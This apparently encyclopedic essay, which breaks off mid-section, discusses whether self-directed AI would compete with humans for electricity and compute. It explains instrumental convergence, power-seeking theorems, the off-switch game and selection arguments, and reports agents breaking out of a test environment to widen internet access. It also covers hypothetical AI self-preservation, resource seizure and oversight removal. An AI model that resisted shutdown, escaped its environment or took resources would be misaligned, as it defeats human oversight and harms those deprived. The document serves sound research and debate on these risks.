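# Whether AI Systems with Needs of Their Own Would Compete with Humans for Resources, and How That Differs from AI That Serves Its Owners

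## What it means for an AI system to have needs of its own

An artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on computer chips, electricity to power and cool them, land and buildings to house them, and money to pay for it all. People want most of these things for other purposes. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand. Not all of that electricity is used for AI, and 3% is a modest share, but the demand is concentrated in a few places. Data centres use around 20% of the metered electricity supply in Ireland and about 25% in the US state of Virginia, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*.

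This consumption raises two worries. One is that AI systems will spend resources on maintaining themselves, making copies of themselves or pursuing their own aims, leaving people without enough. The other is that they will do exactly what their owners want, and everyone else will go short. Either way, a household may no longer be able to afford its electricity, but the causes differ, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

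### Whose demand the electricity serves

A bakery buys flour because its customers want bread. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that the buyer wants the input only for the sake of the output. Similarly, a company normally buys electricity to run a chatbot because customers pay for the answers. The servers "need" power only in the sense that the bakery's oven does. An AI system is *owner-directed* when its use of resources serves what its owner or operator wants. It is *self-directed* when it spends resources on its own upkeep, copies or aims rather than on what its owner or people in general want.

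An AI system that needs upkeep does not necessarily have needs of its own. Systems that serve their owners also need cooling, backups and new chips, and a company may run thousands of copies of one model because each copy earns more than it costs. A rough test is whether spending on the system would continue if the owner lost interest. If it would, because the system holds the money or can keep the owner from cutting it off, the demand is the system's own rather than the owner's.

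Today's AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) mostly count as owner-directed under this test. A human operator supplies their accounts and their *compute* (computing hardware and running time), and can end their work by withdrawing either. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers what would change if an agent could earn money and buy its own compute. The imagined agent makes copies of itself and receives payment into cryptocurrency wallets, which anyone who holds the secret key can control, even a program. All the copies might share one wallet with the developer, who takes the proceeds and can cut off the copies' funds by emptying it. Or each copy might keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. Or each might keep everything. Under the shared wallet, the electricity is still a cost of the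 developer's business. When the copies keep everything, nobody else receives the surplus and the spending is self-directed. The taxed copy falls in between, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, make a similar distinction but base it on the goal that designers build in. "Altruistic" agents exist to satisfy human needs. Such an agent is an asset of its owner, who controls its activation, energy supply, maintenance and decommissioning. "Survival-driven" agents put acquiring energy and improving their own systems first, hold their own resources, and might form separate organisations that compete with humans.

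"Altruistic" overstates how selfless the agents in the first group are. They serve their owners, and Yang and Zhai's examples include agents that secure scarce event tickets or jobs for their users at other people's expense. On this account, a conflict between two such agents is really a conflict between the people they serve. Yang and Zhai describe humans and AI as two species competing for finite resources only when the agents are survival-driven.

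Yang and Zhai do not treat needs as intrinsic in either group. An AI system's needs are whatever is specified by its objective function, the mathematical description of what it optimises. In this vocabulary, a language model trained to predict text has a "self-need" to predict text well, and meeting that need mostly helps people. Needs become a problem only when meeting them takes something away from somebody. Yang and Zhai give the example of deciding whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. A machine can use charging points but not clean air, so an agent weighing its own operation would favour the station, while an agent whose goal is human welfare might not.

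Yang and Zhai think survival-driven designs are unlikely to predominate, because they have little economic use and carry considerable risks, and they assume for the rest of their paper that most agents will serve people. They give no data for this judgement, and it fits poorly with two of their other views. They expect demand for autonomous, self-evolving agents to push AI goals towards "need-driven ones", and one of the research directions they recommend would let agents develop needs. Qu and colleagues also see a commercial motive that Yang and Zhai's judgement leaves out: an agent that depends on no single platform is harder to suspend, which protects its developer's income. They add that other developers may release such agents as experiments.

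### Three sources of self-directed use

Design is one of at least three ways an AI system could come to consume resources for itself, and each requires different evidence.

An AI system can develop needs of its own while pursuing an ordinary task. A *final goal* is sought for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is sought because it helps to reach another goal. A system that is switched off cannot finish its task, and one with more compute can often do the task better, so staying on and acquiring compute can become instrumental goals even when the task involves neither. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) credits this reasoning to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who set it out well before large language models existed. However, a system that pursues these instrumental goals is not always acting for itself. If an owner tells an agent to make money and the agent rents more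 servers to do so, it is still using them for the owner. The demand for resources becomes the system's own when the system takes more than the owner would approve, or keeps them after the owner tells it to stop.

People can also deliberately make survival or copying an AI system's final goal. Hobbyists and artificial-life researchers have pursued *self-replication*, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself, for its own sake. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) which its makers ran on a test network in 2022. They wanted artificial agents that live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans". A more recent example, the Automaton, may only look similar. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, described it in February 2026 as an agent template from a project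 named Conway, with a design rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running or shut down. That rule is a budget constraint rather than a final goal, just as a shop must cover its rent but does not exist to pay it. If a developer collects the surplus from an Automaton, the agent is owner-directed, even though it must cover its own costs.

The remaining route requires no goal. If AI systems are copied with small differences, and some of those differences affect how many further copies are made, behaviour that leads to more copies will become more common. The relevant unit is the *lineage*, a group of copies or successors that share weights (the numbers that training produces) or a training recipe, and so pass on their behaviour. Spore.fun, an experiment developed by Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, deliberately creates these conditions. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports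 that an agent may produce two child agents once its market valuation reaches a threshold, which was 500,000 at the time. An agent whose valuation falls too low "dies", and its remaining assets go to its parent. These thresholds determine which agents can reproduce and which die, whether or not any agent wants offspring.

Selection could also turn an owner-directed system into a self-directed one without anybody intending it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a fictional trading agent that has its own wallet and whose owner dies. The agent keeps earning money and paying for its compute, but nobody is left to notice when its behaviour drifts as underlying models change and memories accumulate. Over the years, the behaviour that remains is whatever pays the agent's bills. The paper is speculative design and includes a fictional technical standard from 2035, so it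 shows a possible mechanism but not how often it would operate. The economist Sylvain Chassang models the selection pressure formally in *Interactive Alignment* (2026). In the model, agents cannot spend on expansion whatever they hand to humans, so selection favours agents that hand over less.

None of the three routes requires consciousness. Bacteria multiply and use up a food supply without, as far as anyone knows, wanting anything. Yang and Zhai link an agent's decisions to "self-awareness", but their conditions for it are continuous perception, feedback and lasting memory, which an engineer could supply without settling what, if anything, the system feels. Qu and colleagues assume that language models are not self-conscious, and their self-funding agent still works. Whether an AI system is conscious would affect whether its interests count morally, but not how much electricity is left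 for everyone else.

### Aligned to whom

An AI system is *aligned* with a person or group if it pursues what they intend. Calling a system aligned without saying with whom is incomplete and causes much confusion.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The paper illustrates the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out applicants' race because he wants fair results, but the program infers race from names and addresses and reproduces the old bias. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds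 a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It does this very well but increases political polarisation, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. His system is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it does what he wants while harming others.

According to Korinek and Balwit, direct alignment can fail in three ways: the operator may misjudge what they want, they may communicate it badly, or the system may turn the goal into the wrong actions. None of these failures involves anyone other than the operator, so fixing all three would not make Mark's users any better off.

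More than two parties can also be involved. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term "developer-alignment" and describes a system that refuses a user's instruction because it conflicts with the system's training. In that case, the system is aligned with its developer but not with its user. The paper also distinguishes alignment from control, since people might still use safety measures to contain a misaligned system. A system could therefore tend to use resources for itself but never have the opportunity to do so.

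"Self-directed" and "misaligned" mean different things. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents that pursue a goal set by the developer, and one of their examples is long-term survival. An agent with that goal follows its developer's instruction while consuming resources for its own sake, and its consumption may still be bad for other people.

### One data centre, four cases

Take a data centre that draws 100 megawatts. The IEA gives this as the scale of a large AI-focused site and compares its yearly consumption to that of 100,000 households. At full draw all year it uses

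$$100\ \text{MW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} = 876{,}000\ \text{MWh},$$

or 0.876 TWh, just under 0.2% of what all data centres used in 2025. The remaining figures are invented for illustration. Let power cost \$80 per megawatt-hour, so that the site's electricity bill is about \$70 million a year. Let the site earn \$50 million a year after all its costs. And let the local grid be slow to expand, so that the extra demand adds \$200 a year to the bill of each of 100,000 nearby households.

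Suppose those households own the data centre in equal shares through a public fund. Each pays \$200 more for power but receives \$500 in profit, so it comes out \$300 ahead. If 100 investors own the shares instead, each investor receives \$500,000 a year and each household is \$200 worse off. The AI system is aligned with its owners in both cases, and only the ownership differs.

Next, suppose that the system is self-directed but keeps to the law. It sells services, pays its \$70 million electricity bill, honours its contracts, and puts the \$50 million surplus into more servers and more copies of itself. It has to meet what Qu and colleagues call the break-even condition,

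$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

which means that its expected revenue must at least cover its operating costs: running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and transaction fees, and absorbing the waste from failed attempts. Its customers and suppliers gain, or they would not trade with it. The households still pay their \$200, and will pay more if the system's growth outruns the grid's. The case also has a legal gap in it, because, as Qu and colleagues point out, legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent actor and normally hold developers, deployers or operators liable. A self-directed system could own property openly only if the law changed. Until then it would need a human or a company as its nominal owner, or a wallet that the courts cannot easily reach.

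Finally, suppose the system takes the resources it uses without permission, by running hidden jobs on its owner's servers or breaking into other people's. The owner, who did well in the investors' case, is now among the first to lose, paying \$70 million a year for electricity and getting little or nothing back.

| Case | Who gains | Who loses | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-directed, widely shared ownership | Nearly all local households; customers | Anyone who pays more for power and holds no share | Little: some people bear a cost without a share in the profit |
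| Owner-directed, few owners | The investors; customers; power suppliers | Households without shares | Ownership is narrow; the AI system works as its owners intend |
| Self-directed, pays its way under property law | Customers and suppliers; the surplus goes into upkeep and copies | Households that pay more for power and get no dividend | The surplus serves no owner, through a failure of alignment or because a developer chose it |
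| Self-directed, takes what it uses | No person, or only by accident; the resources go into upkeep and copies | The owner, the owner's customers, the victims of theft | Alignment with the owner failed, and so did security or law enforcement |

The households end up \$200 worse off, with nothing coming back, under both the 100 investors and the law-abiding self-directed system. But the investors spend at least part of their profits on things that other people make, while a self-directed system may put everything into expansion. A government can tax the investors. It could also tax the system, but only if it can get at the money, which is one reason Qu and colleagues want enforceable obligations attached to such a system's assets, including a power to freeze them.

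How much the households lose in any of these cases depends on how scarce the electricity is. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, outlines a framework by the economist Anton Korinek that treats both people and machines as entities that absorb scarce resources.

There are four views on which of these cases to expect. The first is that almost any final goal gives a capable AI system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, so people would compete with it even if nobody had built it to survive. The second is that wherever AI systems are copied with variation, those that put more into copying themselves will eventually outnumber those that put more into serving people. The third is that AI systems consume resources only to meet their owners' demand and will continue to do so, so the competition is between people. The fourth is that self-directed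 AI systems may come to exist, but people could live alongside them under shared rules of property and trade.

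## The view that almost any goal leads an AI to compete for resources

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a machine can have a reason to preserve itself whatever goal its makers give it. His example is a robot told to fetch a coffee. Nobody has given the robot a wish to survive, but it cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to stay switched on.

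In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also expected them to protect their *utility function*, the score by which they rank outcomes, because a system whose goal changes will stop working towards its current goal. A system could protect itself by making copies in distant places, so that it would survive the loss of one. By a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", rather than an urge like hunger.

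Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the idea into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a system would not come to care about people merely by becoming more intelligent. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. He chose a trivial goal to show that the danger does not depend on a malicious one.

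### Five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system has goals that reach well beyond the task in hand, and it plans how to achieve them.
2. With more compute, electricity and money, it could achieve those goals more fully or more surely.
3. People hold most of these resources, and people can switch the system off.
4. The system's goals give too little weight to leaving people with what they need.
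5. The system can take the resources at a cost below what it gains from them.

If all five premises are true, the system has reason to take resources from people. It need not dislike anyone, and two systems with opposite final goals might both want the same power station. The fifth premise is needed because a system could instead buy what it wants. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who built an early mathematical model of the argument, hold that a rational agent trades only if seizure is too risky or would take too many resources, or if its own values rule it out. A system that trades while it is weak might therefore stop once it is strong.

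Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a longer version of the argument that ends in catastrophe. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make plans using a model of the world, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. His first two premises are that such systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over \$1 trillion of damage, that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that the result will be an existential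 catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. He put the result at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training produces preferences nobody chose, and that a superintelligent system acting on those preferences would use up what people need to live.

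### A need that comes from the wrong goal

On this view, an AI system needs resources such as electricity only as a means to its final goal, and people lose out because they did not intend that goal. Competition for resources is therefore a consequence of failed alignment with the people who built the system, not a separate problem. Carlsmith's definition likewise counts only power-seeking that is unintended and that arises from problems with the system's objectives, so his argument does not cover an AI that buys up farmland because its owner told it to. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the same distinction by classing power-seeking by AI systems as a misalignment risk and the concentration of power among a few people as a systemic one.

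Changing the goal can remove the need. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which a machine pursues what a human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the machine is considering an action that it thinks has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. (These numbers are invented.) If it disables its off switch and acts, the expected value is

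$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 4.$$

If it leaves the switch alone, and the human stops only the bad action, the expected value is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7.$$

So this machine has reason to leave the switch alone. The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human also stopped half of the good actions, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 3.5, and the machine would do better to disable it. The result also depends on the machine sharing the human's aims. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, remarks that the model amounts to the claim that there is no control problem where there is no conflict of interest.

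More abundant resources may not prevent competition if the AI's goal stays wrong. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could use a second power station after taking the first, so building more would not satisfy it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions some unusual exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one that destroys itself to make way for a more capable AI with the same goals.

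### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this claim informally, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove part of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The agent in their model moves between a finite number of states and receives a numerical reward in each. A *reward function*, which represents the agent's goal, sets the reward for each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

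A simplified version of their example has four places where the agent can come to rest:

```
start
 ├── accept shutdown ──> OFF (stays there)
 └── keep running ─────> corridor
                          ├──> A (stays there)
                          ├──> B (stays there)
                          └──> C (stays there)
```

Suppose the agent is perfectly patient, so that only the reward at its final resting place matters. Take four different rewards, say 1, 3, 7 and 10, and share them out among OFF, A, B and C in every possible way. There are 24 ways, and OFF receives the 10 in six of them. In the other 18 the best resting place is A, B or C, and the agent must avoid shutdown to reach it. With $n$ resting places open to a running agent and one OFF state, the share of arrangements that favour running is

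$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 75% for three places and 99.9% for a thousand. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as a larger example. A player who dies can reach only the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other resting states, so most reward functions favour staying alive even if they have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

"Most" in the theorem refers to a count of the ways to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, if one set of resting places contains a relabelled copy of another set, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

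They also define *power* as the average ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent starting in state $s$ can collect under the reward function $R$. The *discount rate* $\gamma$ sets how much weight the agent gives to future reward. When $\gamma$ is near 0, the agent considers only the next step, and when it is near 1, the agent weighs the far future almost as heavily as the present. The formula subtracts the reward for the agent's current state, averages over reward functions and rescales. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, OFF has a power of 1/2, because the agent can collect only the reward there. The corridor has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the best of three random draws.

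These results depend on several assumptions. The agent must be patient. In the tree, an agent that cares only about the next step compares OFF with the corridor, and the shuffles favour each equally often. The agent must also be optimal and always know which state it is in. Shutdown must be a single state with no way out. Finally, every shuffle counts equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice.

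Even with all these assumptions, the theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. The more powerful position is also not always the better choice. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is a detour for most goals and is optimal for only a third of those drawn at random.

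Benson-Tilsen and Soares's 2015 model divides the universe into regions, one of which contains people. In their simplest example, each region consists of bits that are charged, spent or ruined. Ruining a charged bit releases one unit of energy, which can recharge a spent bit in any region. Suppose the people's region has 100 charged bits, another region has 100 spent ones, and the agent values each charged bit in the other region at 1. If it values each of the people's charged bits at 0, it ruins them all and gains 100. If it values them at 0.9 each, it still ruins them all, losing 90 to gain 100. It stops only if it values them above 1 each, and then it has reason to move energy into the people's region. An agent can therefore care about people to some extent and still take their resources, if it cares more about something else.

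### What the theorems leave open

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument that AI would compete for resources needs at least the second claim, plus a reason to think that the agent would take what other people need. Thorstad thinks that the theorems do not establish the third claim and that the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources is a conjecture.

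Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. He replaces OFF in the tree with a sealed region called Dreamland, where the agent can move freely among 97 harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, but can never leave. Dreamland then contains 97 of the 100 resting places, so 97% of the arrangements favour going there. If the count is a good guide to what AI systems will do, designers could make them safe by adding a Dreamland. But the count may be a poor guide, because a sophisticated agent would see that the 97 states are much alike, and in that case the original count is a poor guide to shutdown too.

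A defender can drop the counting argument and keep Russell's. The robot has a reason to stay on because it can fetch coffee more easily while running, and relabelling states doesn't change that. This seems right, but the theorem then adds little. How strongly a system would resist shutdown depends on what it wants, and designers have some influence over that. Thorstad makes the same point about the bit universe, where designers could give the people's region a high weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a reasonable answer, which is that their agent would then fill the region with charged bits. People don't want that from the place they live, so a high weight on the wrong measure of their welfare doesn't protect them.

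In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis on agents with random desires. He finds that rationality alone favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires or keep its options open. Thorstad takes this to show that only a few instrumental goals follow when little is assumed about an AI's designers, and that gaining power over people is not one of them. Thorstad also reports Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. However, people are unpredictable, so an agent that wanted to leave less to chance might try to control them or hold large reserves. That objection depends on facts about the agent's situation that the assumption of random desires does not include. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024)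 examines an earlier step in the argument, what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support dangerous convergence.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism about designers. They agree that designers will try to choose a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) then dropped the assumption of optimality. They studied decision rules ranging from optimal to random, including rules that learn from experience, and found that many are *retargetable*, meaning that changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. Where more of the possible outcomes require power, most settings lead to power-seeking. This answers the objection that real systems are not optimal, but the result is still about the proportion of settings, and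 developers do not pick settings at random.

### Goals that a system can finish

Bostrom argues, according to Gans, that an AI may keep using resources even when its goal is limited. For example, a system told to make one million paperclips and stop can never be completely sure it has finished, so it makes more in case it miscounted. If told to make exactly one million, it builds more and more computing hardware to check the count.

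How much harm this does depends on what else the system cares about. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and a careful count leaves a one-in-a-million chance of error. Further checking can then add at most 0.000001 to the expected value. A system with no other concerns would still pursue that gain, but one with even a slight aversion to using other people's resources would stop. So would a system that thought seizing resources had more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading people to undo its work. Bostrom's answer therefore works against a capped goal only when taking more resources has no downside for the system.

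Time limits have a similar effect. A robot that cares only about delivering coffee within ten minutes has a reason to avoid being switched off during that time, but none to buy a power station that takes years to build. Its impatience corresponds to a low discount rate in the theorem. It might still take a resource close at hand, such as another customer's place in the queue. But some owners will set open-ended goals, such as increasing a company's profits, and Carlsmith's second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build capable planning systems.

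Thorstad suggests other protections, such as making the agent averse to risk, or multiplying the value of each act by the estimated probability that humans would not judge it catastrophic. Suppose seizing a power station is worth 1,000 to the system but has a 1% chance of passing that test, while buying electricity is worth 50 and has a 99% chance. The scores are 10 and 49.5, so the system buys. The rule fails if the seizure is worth enough. At 10,000, it scores 100, and the system seizes the station. Thorstad also proposes squaring the probability, which cuts that score to 1, or ruling out any act whose probability falls below a set threshold. These protections assume that the system does not distort its estimates and that designers can write the rule into its goals, which is the harder condition to meet with trained systems.

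### An AI with a control problem of its own

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts the paperclip argument's main premises and asks whether the AI would go through with it. His model is a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and a person of strength $s$ holds resources $f(s)$. The AI starts with no strength. It can acquire strength $y$ at a cost of $c(y)$ and then take everything held by people weaker than that, so it chooses $y$ to maximise

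$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

If a little more strength always brings in more than it uses up, the AI takes everything. Suppose $f(s)=100$ for every $s$, so that people hold 100 units in total, and $c(y)=40y^2$. Extra strength brings in resources at a rate of 100 and uses them up at a rate of $80y$, which never reaches 100. The AI therefore increases its strength to $y=1$, seizes all 100 units, uses 40 of them on strength and keeps 60. With $c(y)=100y^2$, extra strength uses up resources at a rate of $200y$, so the AI stops at $y=0.5$. It takes 50 units from the weaker half of the population, uses 25 of them on strength and leaves the stronger half alone.

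Gans then also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI now faces the same problem as its human makers, because a power-gathering subordinate would become stronger than it and take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. Since some paperclips are better than none, it never switches the subordinate on. It may still create research AIs, because they do not gather power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that such an AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade and could not make people worse off. The claim that people could not be made worse off does not follow outside his model, which has no market prices. A law-abiding AI that buys a lot of electricity can still raise its neighbours' bills.

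Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give its subordinate the goal of gathering power and handing over the proceeds. He argues that the subordinate could never be certain its job was done, so it would keep some resources for itself in case it needed more power later, just as Bostrom's machine keeps counting paperclips. He is less sure about an AI that can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals, and says the danger returns with that kind of system.

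Gans's result therefore depends on whether an AI can become more powerful without creating something that has different aims. A language model can run as many copies with the same weights. Those copies can still behave differently in different circumstances, but a system that expands by copying itself has a much easier control problem than people do when they build an AI from scratch. It could also rent more servers without creating another AI. Gans's argument does constrain a system that must train a more capable successor, because the system puts its own goal at risk if it does not know how to align that successor.

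### Whether trained models have goals of this kind

These arguments assume that the system has goals, and the theorems treat the reward function as the goal. Turner later rejected this view. In May 2023 he added a note to an earlier post on the result, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it misrepresents the role of rewards. Rewards adjust the system's weights during training. A system rewarded for correct answers may end up valuing correct answers, valuing the approval that came with them, or having nothing that could properly be called a goal. Thorstad makes a related distinction between what is rewarded in training and what a system learns to pursue internally, and notes that researchers disagree about whether AI systems will learn to pursue any internal objective.

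Philosophers have also recently questioned whether an AI would keep a goal long enough to amass resources for it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The usual counterexample is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors accepts that an agent who believes an act is wrong may have a reason to avoid becoming someone who would do it. But that is a moral reason, and the convergence thesis is supposed to hold without moral reasons. Gallow, by contrast, finds a bias towards preserving desires even when the desires are random. The disagreement matters most for plans that take decades, because an AI that might drop its goal next year has less reason to build power stations for it now.

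The evidence from trained models is about behaviour, and short-range goals explain it more easily than long-range ones. Grey and Segerie say that current systems already show early examples of misalignment, including finding unintended ways to score well on a task. In August 2026 the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had worked to improve their internet access because it might be generally useful. This is the instrumental reasoning Omohundro described, and it arose in agents whose assigned task was only to solve a set of test problems. It supports the second premise much more than the first, because agents that cared only about passing the test would have had the same reason to want better access.

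## The view that selection favours AI systems that copy themselves

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler applied its theory to machines in an article called "Darwin among the Machines". He predicted, as Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*, that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants" and that people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. Lo and Zhao (2026) examine this conjecture in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

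The modern argument relies only on the selection effect described earlier, by which behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common. Unlike Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, it does not require AI systems to have goals or to plan. It also does not depend on the assumption, common in early predictions of this kind, that evolution drives life towards ever greater perfection, with machines as the next step.

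### Variation, inheritance and success

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases the argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions do not require DNA, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. Companies and armies adapt models to different tasks, so there are many variants. Developers build new systems by copying old ones, and even a model trained from scratch inherits its design and much of its training data. Customers and developers adopt some systems more widely than others.

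Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. This habit can spread without the lions understanding its effect. Similarly, suppose two AI systems do the same job equally well, but one is easy to switch off and the other has become embedded in a company's daily operations. When the company cuts costs, it switches off the first. The next generation of systems then descends from the one that was harder to remove, although neither the company nor the system planned this.

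Small advantages compound. If one variant leaves 5% more copies per generation than the original, then after 100 generations the ratio between them has changed by a factor of

$$1.05^{100} \approx 131.$$

A variant that began as one copy for every million of the original would number 131 per million after 100 generations and would equal the original in number after about 283. How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, so 100 generations would take 25 to 100 years. Hendrycks expects AI systems eventually to develop their own successors, with several generations passing in minutes.

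The factor of 131 is also only a ratio, so the original variant could be growing too, but more slowly. People who relied on it would then lose nothing, unless both variants drew on a resource that cannot grow with them.

Hendrycks thinks competition will determine which AI variants spread. In his scenario, companies give AI agents broad instructions with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the weaker limit has every option the other has and a few more, so it earns more on average and other companies copy it. Companies that review every decision fall behind those that don't. As months pass without an obvious mistake, companies remove the checks to save money.

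He supports this with the history of the field. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Later systems learned from data, and today's language models have abilities that their developers did not anticipate. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because the newer systems performed better. This is evidence that people will give up oversight for performance, but much weaker evidence that the systems that spread are the ones inclined to copy themselves, since an opaque system can still work entirely for its owner.

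Natural selection also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it might do so between people and AI systems. Animals often help relatives, who carry many of the same genes, but AI systems are much more closely related to each other than to people. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but Hendrycks thinks this would work between people and AI only while people have something useful to offer.

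### A market for machines that make machines

Owners might stop buying self-promoting systems that cost them money. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether that would be enough to keep such systems from spreading. In its model, machines work for firms and do not fight people, who own the firms and the electricity. Every firm tries to make a profit.

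Firms use machines and electricity to produce output, which can be new machines or consumer goods. The electricity supply is fixed. Each machine runs an AI with a number $h$, and the AI puts the first $h$ units of its output into new machines and the rest into consumer goods. It also installs its own code on every machine it makes, so those machines inherit $h$. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it, but they cannot rewrite its code.

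Suppose there are 100 units of electricity and total output is

$$Y=\frac{4HE}{H+E},$$

where $H$ is the number of machines and $E$ is the electricity they use. (The formula and numbers are invented for illustration.) Machines last one period, so the economy has to replace them. With 100 machines, output is 200, of which 100 units replace the machines and 100 are left for people. No other number of machines leaves people with more. With 300 machines, output is 300 and all of it goes into replacing machines, which leaves people with nothing. In the first case each machine has $h=1$, meaning that it makes one copy of itself and then turns to consumer goods.

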